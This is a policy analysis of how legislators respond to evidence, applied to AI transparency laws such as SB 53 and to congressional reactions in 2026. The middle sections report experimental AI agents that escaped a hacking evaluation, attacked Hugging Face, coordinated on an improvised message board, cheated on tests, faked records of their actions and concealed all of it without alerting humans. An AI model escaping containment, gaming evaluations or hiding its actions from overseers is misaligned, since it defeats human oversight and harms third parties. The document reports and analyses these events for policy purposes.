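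The New Mexico legislators learned what was popular, not whether a policy would work. For AI, a district poll might therefore motivate legislators more than a system card. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. But legislators learn less about their own voters from a national figure than from a local one, and people who want more regulation may still base their votes on other issues.

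Brazilian mayors acted on evidence that a policy works, at least when acting was easy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. Mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on such policies, so the researchers estimated the effect of attending from the difference between all the invited mayors and the rest.

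Fifteen to 24 months after Hjort and colleagues' session for Brazilian mayors, 31.7 percent of municipalities in the comparison group were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised adoption by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. Since most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points. The policy was also unusually easy to adopt. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap and not obviously politically sensitive, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without the kind of legislative vote an AI bill needs.

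In a separate experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They then saw the result of a real study and, on average, moved their estimates about a third of the way toward it, though about a quarter of them did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but apparently not as much more as the difference in size justified. An official who gives too little weight to a study's size could also give a weak AI safety test too much credit.

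### Politicians who misread the figures

Danish politicians were much worse at interpreting evidence when it touched on an old political dispute. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues showed 954 politicians figures on two suppliers of a public service and asked which performed better, a question with only one correct answer. When the suppliers were labelled public and private, politicians tended to favour the answer that matched their existing views, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

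The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but it strengthened it, according to a summary on PoliSciData, a site for teaching political science. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, rehabilitation after surgery and road maintenance, and largely the same results among ordinary voters. A longer system card might therefore just give each side more material to quote in support of its existing view.

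One possible remedy is to ask people to justify their reading of such figures, but Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians resisted this more than the public did. They suspect that the job, rather than the kind of person who seeks it, makes politicians resistant. Among voters, the request worked best on those most interested in politics, the group one might expect to behave most like politicians. Perhaps politicians are so used to defending their positions that they answer a request for reasons with a prepared defence.

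Hjort and colleagues looked for a similar bias among Brazilian mayors and found none on average. The mayors probably tied less of their political identity to whether a programme helped children in Jamaica than Danish politicians did to private schools and hospitals. The contrast suggests that evidence is most likely to influence politicians before their parties take sides on an issue.

American AI policy may be losing that advantage. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses a survey and a case study to examine how AI policy in state legislatures becomes partisan after a start that appeared bipartisan. This favours early disclosure, since legislators are more likely to use a report to argue for their existing positions once those positions have hardened.

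### Waiting for a complaint

Outside experiments, legislators don't normally receive short briefings on randomly chosen documents. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered an explanation of how facts do reach Congress, comparing two ways of overseeing federal agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations. In a "fire alarm" system, they create rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain.

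McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms to police patrols. A patrol takes time, may examine agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and is rarely noticed by voters. A legislator who answers a complaint helps someone who is likely to be grateful. Legislators who seem to neglect oversight may therefore have decided to let other people look for problems.

On this account, a technical filing has no effect on legislators until someone who can understand it finds a problem and has a reason to complain publicly. The Midas Project did this by comparing OpenAI's system card with the company's safety framework. Journalists and campaigners have used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of industrial pollution, in a similar way.

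SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use are badly suited to a system that relies on watchdogs to alert legislators, because watchdogs cannot see them. If the Office of Emergency Services does not study the summaries itself, a developer could report a serious danger without anyone alerting legislators.

McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about government agencies, which often have critics with a personal stake. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it and can call a member of Congress. The people an AI catastrophe might harm have suffered no loss yet and don't know they would be among the victims, so legislators depend on a few advocacy groups and journalists to raise the alarm.

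Those groups also face the credibility problem that Camp and colleagues found. A complaint may still help if it leads a legislator to ask a trusted aide to check the facts. The watchdog then brings the document to the aide's attention, and the aide's account persuades the legislator, but only if the aide can understand the document.

### Waiting for an event

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put more weight on the limits of legislators' attention. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argued that a legislature can deal seriously with only a few subjects at once. It leaves most subjects to specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups, and policy changes little for years while warnings accumulate without being acted on.

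Legislators may ignore information about a subject until an accident, a scandal or a new way of describing the problem puts it on the agenda. They may then respond far more strongly than the latest fact would justify, because they are also catching up on what they ignored. This would explain why a minor event sometimes produces a major law while years of careful reports produce none. Zelizer cites Jones and Baumgartner among the scholars who found that legislators have too much information and aren't sure which of it to trust.

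The two accounts give different predictions for AI disclosures:

| Situation | If legislators wait for complaints | If legislators wait for events |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a worrying result in a public system card | No response | No response, though someone may find the result after an incident |
| A watchdog complains about the result in a quiet month | Some legislators ask questions | Most legislators ignore the complaint |
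| The watchdog complains just after a major AI incident | Some legislators ask questions | Hearings and bills, perhaps going well beyond the complaint |
| A company reports the result only in a confidential filing | No response | No response unless an incident leads someone to demand the filing |

Complaints and events often arrive together, so the best test of which one moves legislators is a month without events. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Congress's interest in the risk of losing control of AI models grew after the cyber incidents of 2026. That fits the view that events draw legislators' attention, but it does not rule out the view that complaints move them, because the incidents also gave critics something to complain about.

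If Baumgartner and Jones are right, a disclosure law partly serves to build an archive for later use. After an accident, a system card that nobody read when it was published could show that the company already knew of a weakness. It could also help legislative staff draft a more precise bill before attention moves elsewhere. The archive is useful only if the company recorded the right facts and somebody can find them quickly.

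In one experiment, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information or only described the think tank. The researchers measured legislators' attention to AI by counting clicks on further material, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance.

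The stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the basic description, and expert information did about as well, according to The Living Library. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own summary for LSE, reports that messages about ethical harm engaged legislators as much as messages about economic competition, regardless of party. A click does not show how a legislator will vote, but the result suggests that legislators do not ignore technical facts altogether. They took an interest when someone selected the facts and sent them in a readable form, which a company does not do by posting a system card on its website.

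### Who can read the documents

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies at the request of its committees and turn technical research into something legislators could use. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, which set out policy options rather than telling members how to vote. After Republicans won control of Congress, they ended the office's funding in 1995. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year.

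The Government Accountability Office has since taken on some of this work and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also answers members' questions. So Congress still has people who can read a system card, though it lacks a separate office whose main job is to assess new technologies for its committees.

The state legislature Zelizer studied abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a reorganization unrelated to veterans. The median House member cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans' bills in the assembly before the change and 4.7 percent in the assembly after it. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. This was not an experiment, and the committee may have promoted veterans' bills as well as explained them. Still, the drop is consistent with members becoming less willing to support bills they understood less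 well.

Members of Congress can also bring in experts temporarily. Wagstaff, who has a doctorate in computer science and had worked on machine learning for space exploration at NASA, came to Washington on a fellowship for scientists and advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff, 2026). Someone with that background could explain to a senator what a test result means, but a temporary adviser in one office can't replace permanent staff on the committees that write the laws.

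Surveys of legislators and their aides measure opinions about AI more than knowledge of it. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of congressional aides favoured a combination of federal and state AI rules, and that the average age of Congress's 12,000 aides is 27. Young aides may well know more about AI than the members they work for, but the survey's question about who should regulate AI did not test whether they could judge a safety evaluation.

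In Ohio, 40 of the state's 132 legislators answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Most said they used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, but there was confusion about how to regulate it and who should, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Legislators who answer a poll on AI may be more interested in it than their colleagues. Still, new information could change the minds of those who are unsure. Legislators who use chatbots could also ask one to summarize a long system card, although the chatbot might come from the company that wrote the card.

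### From veterans' bills to AI

The experiments are good evidence that information sometimes affects officials. The clearest effect on legislators' positions came from short, in-person briefings by a trusted staff member, which suggests that this is a good way to present information. These findings should apply to AI as much as to other technical subjects.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state Zelizer studied represented veterans, and only one of the 16 bills drew any votes against it. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on a prominent issue such as Obamacare. A bill requiring AI developers to pass outside audits would face companies with money, lobbyists and their own experts. If an aide briefed a member on an alarming test result, the developer might explain it away within hours.

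Even the full effect could be small in a vote. If briefings changed votes as much as they changed cosponsorship, by 5 percentage points, briefing everyone in a 99-member house would change about five votes. That could decide a close vote on AI. But if the members whom briefings led to cosponsor were sympathizers who would have voted yes anyway, the briefings would not change the result, though the early support might still help the bill get a hearing.

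AI disclosures also differ from the information tested in these studies. Zelizer's reports explained what particular bills would do, and the Brazilian session presented a policy that mayors could adopt. A system card describes a model and its dangers, so a legislator may believe all of it and still not know whether to require an audit, a security standard or nothing.

These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether learning of a danger leads legislators to look for a remedy. They better support using disclosures when a bill is already under discussion. Committee staff could then write a page on the relevant test results and what the bill would change about them, and go through it with members before the vote.

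## How Congress responded to the AI incidents disclosed in 2026

The experiments do not show whether legislators who learn of a danger look for a remedy. In 2026 members of Congress learned of one when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had hacked another company. A single episode has no comparison group, so it can't show what Congress would have done without the disclosures. But the members who wrote to OpenAI usually cited their sources, so it is possible to trace which disclosures reached them.

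### From the hack to the first letters

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, with some safeguards lowered. Hundreds of agents running on these models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

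Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and said it suspected an AI agent. On July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. The statement was voluntary, but Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI may have had little choice except over the timing. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), dated July 29, urged Congress to act before a worse disaster forced it to.

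Twenty-nine House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions on August 10 (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They cited Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's posts, reporting by Politico and Reuters, and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents running on an OpenAI model had taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts. They asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and they wanted the company to publish its logs.

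One of the members' questions concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released in February without certain safeguards because it judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy. They asked what OpenAI would do now that its models clearly had that autonomy. OpenAI had explained its reasoning in the system card, but the members cited no source, so their staff may have found it in press coverage or the Midas Project's complaint. Either way, legislators used a technical admission from February six months later, once an event had made it relevant.

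OpenAI published its own investigation on August 26. METR published an outside investigation the same day, after OpenAI gave it and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, limited access. The findings were much worse than OpenAI's first statement suggested. Roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 had joined the attack. Some faked records of what they had done, and none alerted a human.

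OpenAI answered Casar on August 31, largely by referring him to material that it and others had already published. Casar (2026) called this insufficient in a second letter on September 2, but the new reports had allowed him to be more specific. In August he had asked when the agents first got onto the internet. In September he wrote that they had first crossed OpenAI's boundary on May 26, and that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after security warnings on June 27 and July 5. He also singled out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them.

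### What the senators had read

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, relied on rather different evidence in their September 9 letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The year before, they had jointly introduced a bill that would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced models.

Blumenthal (2026) relied mostly on outside sources. His footnotes cite METR's investigation, a New York Times article on the limits OpenAI had placed on that investigation, a website where researchers documented nearly 20,000 posts that agents had left on an abandoned German site, a thread on a technology forum, and two researchers' posts on X. He noted that OpenAI had described its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable" when it released the model on September 3. His source for OpenAI's admission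 was one of the posts on X. Someone who understood the admission had evidently brought it to a wider audience, much as the fire-alarm account of oversight predicts.

He asked seven questions and wanted answers by September 24. They covered every escape by OpenAI's agents, the restrictions on the outside investigators, and the reasons for releasing a model that was harder to monitor so soon after the hack. One question was about specific design changes in Astra that might make its reasoning harder for people to follow, which a senator's office could hardly have asked about in July.

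Hawley began a formal investigation in response to findings in OpenAI's own report, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He called it "reckless" that the company had not done more once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and asked for internal documents. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* adds that he criticized the limited view given to the outside investigators and asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

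The table sorts the main disclosures by how they became public.

| Disclosure | How it became public | Members who used it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning on GPT-5.3-Codex, February | System card, a type of document required by SB 53 | Casar and colleagues, source not given |
| Hugging Face's notice, July 16 | Voluntary, by the victim | Casar and colleagues |
| OpenAI's admission, July 21 | Voluntary | Casar and colleagues; Blumenthal |
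| Length of the agents' time online and a second target, July 28 | Journalists | Casar and colleagues |
| British tests of an OpenAI model, August 4 | Outside investigators | Casar and colleagues |
| OpenAI's investigation, August 26 | Voluntary | Casar; Hawley |
| METR's investigation, August 26 | Outside investigators, with access that OpenAI granted | Casar; Blumenthal; Hawley |
| Limits on the outside investigation, September 3 | Journalists | Blumenthal |
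| Agents' posts on the German website | Outside investigators | Blumenthal |
| Astra's reduced monitorability, September 3 | OpenAI at release, when SB 53 also requires a risk summary | Blumenthal, through a researcher's post |

Legislators used disclosures, but the law had required few of them. OpenAI volunteered much of the central information, and journalists and researchers supplied details that it had omitted. OpenAI decided what to redact, which period the investigators could examine and which of Casar's questions to answer, although an opponent of disclosure laws could still conclude that voluntary publication works well enough. OpenAI's report also helped to bring on a Senate investigation, which could lead another company to publish less. That would be illegal if the law required the report.

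Some of the secondhand information that reached officials was also confused. Blumenthal wrote, citing the Times, that OpenAI had provided data on only a single week of the operation. Casar wrote that investigators had six days of supervised access to material from June 26 to July 13. The one-week figure may be a garbled version of the six days of access. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states and stated that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, though OpenAI had said it never intended to release it. A standard public report might have prevented such mistakes.

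### What SB 53 required

State officials had said that the hack fell below SB 53's threshold for a critical safety incident. Since it injured nobody, only the law's deception clause could have covered it. The agents did try to hide what they were doing, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit. But the clause also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so the officials' reading is plausible, though a lawyer could dispute it.

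OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. Developers report through a confidential portal, so the public wouldn't necessarily know. Casar had asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the hack, and he complained that OpenAI named none in its answer.

Even a prompt filing might not have reached Congress, because SB 53 allows but does not require state officials to forward incident reports to the federal government. If officials don't forward them, members of Congress have to rely on the published documents or on someone in California telling them.

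### Bills without a majority

By mid-September, many members of Congress wanted to act on AI but disagreed on how. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes their positions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was promoting the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced in July with Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would combine federal transparency requirements with a temporary preemption of state laws, and Trahan said it should "just be the start".

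Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that built on one from the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was helping them and hoped to take up AI legislation, but doubted whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted independent testing and opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard.

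President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, two of the people best placed to stop a bill, saw little need for one. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Both men were reacting mainly to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, and more facts about Hugging Face would probably not have changed their answers. Johnson objected to the effects of restricting American companies, which a report on an AI incident does not address.

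Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax, though he wanted regulation to begin with the industry. On September 16, three House Republicans and seven Democrats called the recent incidents "warning shots" and urged House leaders to advance legislation quickly (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved.

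Several of the proposals under discussion, including Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, were older than the hack. Blumenthal wrote that the incident showed the need for the auditing and oversight in that bill, so the disclosures gave him a new argument for something he already wanted. This resembles Zelizer's finding that briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already sympathetic.

Legislators also proposed more drastic measures around the time of the hack. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, with Casar sponsoring the House version (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies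 would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing a broader AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible".

### The hearing and after

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on September 30. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, so senators heard about OpenAI's agents from outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that those on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to conceal it. Painter said hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes how the senators responded.

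The senators drew different lessons from the same testimony. Hawley asked why companies should not pay for the damage their AI causes. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies never report many incidents publicly, which is an argument for mandatory disclosure. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried about falling behind China, though Ernst also wanted stronger safeguards. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. METR's findings could not settle that disagreement, because it was about how China would behave.

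The witnesses also proposed remedies. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, recommended independent evaluations throughout development. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it was not careless. The system cards and incident reports had described dangers without proposing rules to address them.

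Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by late November. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relays New York Times reporting that bipartisan efforts were gaining momentum, but slow procedure and rival committees were holding them back. Gallego had proposed a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena executives. Trahan and Obernolte had released a revised outline of their bill. The White House had obtained the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from AI companies that imposed no new legal duties.

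Four months is not long for Congress to write a law, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the disclosures failed. The letters and the hearing are not a sign that a law was coming either, because Congress has often taken an interest in technology without legislating. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but Congress had done little to follow up, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

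### The figure Congress did not get

California's lawsuit of November 16 revealed some of what House members had wanted to know since August. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Casar's group had asked how many times OpenAI's models had accessed the internet without authorization and how often they had exceeded their permissions. Those questions don't exactly match the state's count, but full answers would have revealed many of the same incidents.

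OpenAI could ignore a question from Casar with little legal risk, because a letter from a member of Congress is only a request. California's Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and reported the admission less than seven weeks later, though he accused OpenAI of withholding most of what he had asked for. The legal power to demand information therefore seems to have been more effective than a public letter.

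The suit's caption cites general law rather than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones, so the state may be able to use violations of other statutes to support its case. But even without a transparency law, the state could have made its main accusations, that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it through careless testing.

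The penalties also differ. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, plus restitution and any profits from the violations. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted each misled customer separately, the total could be far larger. The state also seeks orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter more to the company than the fines.

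If the state wins, it will have imposed duties on one developer through a court, without a new law from the Legislature. This could make a stronger statute seem less urgent, or show legislators which duties a statute should contain. The California Attorney General called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and evidence for that claim could be as useful to Congress as to the court.

### A warning before anyone had been harmed

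In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a leap in the hacking ability of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It therefore limited access to selected organizations so that they could use the model to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

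Both cases involved AI models that could hack, and both companies disclosed them voluntarily. Anthropic's April announcement described a danger in advance, while OpenAI's described an attack on an identifiable victim. If legislators responded mainly to information about capabilities, Anthropic's announcement should have prompted a serious search for new rules. If they waited for an event, the larger response should have come after July.

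The record fits the second pattern better, though the evidence on Mythos Preview is thin. On August 4, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues questioned the Trump administration's oversight of frontier models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In a letter, they asked how the government judged a model's risk to national security and how its voluntary system for reviewing models before release would work. The letter covered the handling of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and came after the hack, so it is hard to attribute to the April announcement.

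The two disclosures might also have had different effects for other reasons. Anthropic described a danger and a precaution together, which left legislators with less to demand from the company. OpenAI had to explain why its precautions had failed, and its partial answers gave members a reason to keep asking questions. The hack may also have got more attention because Anthropic's April disclosure had made people take AI hacking seriously. If so, that disclosure contributed to the later response even though few members cited it.

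### Why Congress paid attention

The direct damage from the hack was modest. OpenAI said the hack had not affected its customer data or services, and Hugging Face reported that only five customer datasets had been accessed. The attack alarmed legislators mainly because of what it suggested about future agents. They could not have recognized this without OpenAI's admission that its own agents were responsible and METR's account of how those agents had cooperated and hidden their actions.

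The warnings from AI researchers in September are a rival explanation. CyberScoop reported that on September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that AI's own developers think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hawley cited such estimates in a letter dated the day after Coxon's announcement, and the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* presents his investigation as a response to concern over the warnings.

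The warnings don't explain all of Congress's response. Casar sent both of his letters before Coxon resigned, Blumenthal did not mention predictions of extinction, and Hawley also had detailed complaints about OpenAI's August report. But the warnings probably made the incident seem more urgent and helped turn it into a broader debate about whether AI might escape human control. A transparency report would not have had the same effect. A researcher's resignation makes a better news story, and listeners may also find a warning more credible when the researcher gave up a job to make it.

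SB 53 would have done little to encourage that kind of warning, because its whistleblower protections do not cover statements to the public.

Congress is usually away from Washington for most of August, which may partly explain why the letters and hearing came in September. The midterm elections in November also gave members a reason to show concern about an issue on which most Americans wanted more government action, but left little time to pass a bill. An approaching election may therefore lead to more letters and speeches while making a law less likely in the short run.

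Some members of Congress stayed interested in AI safety after the midterm elections, which suggests that they wanted more than a campaign issue. On November 19 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader, urging them to put AI safety on their agenda from the first day. Work on the FRONTIER Act also continued. A better test will come in 2027, when members can no longer blame the approaching midterms for the lack of a vote.

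## Earlier disclosure laws and what followed them

Congress had only four months to respond to the AI incidents of 2026, while some older disclosure laws in other industries have had decades to lead to stronger regulation. Three of the five laws below preceded stronger rules that lasted. The British and European laws have a less encouraging record.

| Disclosure law | What companies had to reveal | Who used it | Stronger rule that followed | Delay |
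|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts railroad commission, 1869 | Accounts, rates and the causes of accidents | The commissioners, newspapers, shippers | Federal power to set maximum rates, 1906 | 37 years |
| US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, 1975 | Mortgage lending in each neighbourhood | Community groups, reporters, economists | Community Reinvestment Act, 1977 | 2 years |
| US Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Pounds of each listed chemical that each plant released | Environmental groups, reporters, members of Congress | Limits on 189 toxic air pollutants, 1990 | 4 years |
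| EU non-financial reporting directive, 2014 | Policies and risks on the environment, workers and human rights | Investors, campaign groups | Due-diligence duties, 2024, cut back by 2026 | 10 years |
| UK Modern Slavery Act, section 54, 2015 | Steps taken against slavery in supply chains | Campaign groups, some investors | Only narrow duties on public bodies | n/a |

### A railroad commission that could only publish

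The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners could investigate railroads, publish its findings and recommend changes. Its leading member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., wrote in 1879 that the commissioners had "no power, except to recommend and report", as quoted in the history magazine American Heritage.

They achieved a good deal anyway. After a collision at Revere killed 29 people in 1871, Adams publicized its causes and pressed the companies to adopt better brakes and signals. A Kirkus review of Thomas McCraw's *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), which tells the story, credits Adams with negotiating safety reforms and using disclosure to influence rates.

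Stronger rules came much later. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required interstate railroad rates to be reasonable, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 let a federal commission set maximum rates. Massachusetts replaced its own board in 1913 with a commission that had wider powers. So much else happened to American railroads over 37 years that it is hard to give the Massachusetts reports much credit for the federal law.

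Adams did not intend the commission to lead to rate-setting either. He had lobbied for it because he believed expert, apolitical bodies should oversee the railroads, according to *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)*, an encyclopedia entry. He thought well-informed public opinion could achieve most of what other reformers wanted to achieve by compulsion.

Illinois set rates without trying disclosure first. The state created a railroad commission in 1871 and two years later told the commission to draw up maximum rates. Farmers and merchants there already knew what the railroads charged them, and they were angry enough to elect legislators who would act. Disclosure was therefore not a necessary first step, and Adams's success with it may have delayed rate-setting in Massachusetts.

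Some historians doubt that these commissions restrained the railroads at all. *The Progressive Era*, a partisan history by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, published by the Mises Institute, argues that the companies welcomed state commissions and tried to use them to form cartels. If so, the later rules may have been stronger but not what the public wanted.

### Mortgages by neighbourhood

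In the early 1970s, community groups in Chicago and other American cities accused banks of redlining, or taking deposits from a neighbourhood but refusing to lend there. The banks denied it, and nobody outside the banks had the lending figures to check. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made banks and savings institutions in metropolitan areas publish the number and value of their mortgages in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. The Act required only disclosure, and its text stated that Congress did not intend to encourage the allocation of credit.

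Two years later, Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act. The act required bank regulators to assess whether each bank met the credit needs of its whole community, including poorer neighbourhoods, and to consider that assessment when the bank applied to merge or open a branch. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored both laws, told the Senate in 1977 that the new data had removed any doubt that redlining existed.

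Proxmire's statement is direct evidence that a legislator used the data. Banks published their first figures in 1976, and he introduced the stronger bill in January 1977. But he and the neighbourhood groups had wanted action before the figures came out, and the data strengthened their argument for it.

In 1988 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution published "The Color of Money", a series by Bill Dedman that used the lenders' reports to show that white neighbourhoods consistently received more loans than black neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The next year, Congress made lenders report the race, sex and income of each applicant and whether they approved the loan. It also made regulators publish their ratings of banks under the Community Reinvestment Act.

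The 1989 amendments mainly required more disclosure, though they are often counted as a success for it. They came 21 years after the strongest rule, the Fair Housing Act's 1968 ban on racial discrimination in mortgage lending. In this case disclosure helped the government and the public enforce that ban. After Dedman's series, the Justice Department investigated an Atlanta lender and reached a settlement with it in 1992.

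The fuller data showed that lenders rejected black and Hispanic applicants more than twice as often as white ones, but even these data did not prove discrimination because they left out credit histories and debts. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had to collect that information separately. After accounting for these factors, they found that race still mattered, though much less than the raw figures suggested.

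### Pounds of chemicals

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Less than two years later, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required manufacturers to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical every plant had released into the air, water and land. Most of these releases were legal, and the law did not require anyone to reduce them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected the reports in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

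Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, call the inventory a last-minute, little-noticed addition to the law. The EPA and most environmental groups took little interest, because publishing information seemed weak beside pollution limits backed by penalties. Even so, an amendment to make polluters report dangerous emissions publicly passed the House by only one vote, 212 to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund* (1985).

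Russell (1988), in *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink*, reported that Senator Frank Lautenberg and other sponsors hoped the data would get Congress to act on toxic air pollution. Representative James Florio believed that people who had the information "won't stop there". Union Carbide's chairman similarly warned that "frightened, angry people will demand action" and urged managers to talk to their neighbours before the figures came out.

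Companies had to file by July 1988, but not much happened at first. That autumn Russell found remarkably little public reaction, partly because outsiders could hardly get access to the reports, which were held as about 70,000 separate forms in a processing centre in Washington.

The response began after the EPA totaled the emissions data, in a first computer summary dated February 22, 1989. At a press conference on March 22, Representative Mickey Leland (1989) of Texas announced that industry was releasing 2.4 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, far more than earlier estimates, and called for a law requiring the best available controls. On the same day, the National Wildlife Federation published *Danger Downwind* (Poje, Dean and Burke, 1989), a report on the data. The report ranked the states by emissions and listed in detail what Congress should put in a bill, from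 technology standards to a board that would investigate chemical accidents.

Three weeks later, the EPA (1989) raised the total for air to 2.7 billion pounds. "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act," said its administrator, William Reilly, who announced that President George H. W. Bush's administration would propose one.

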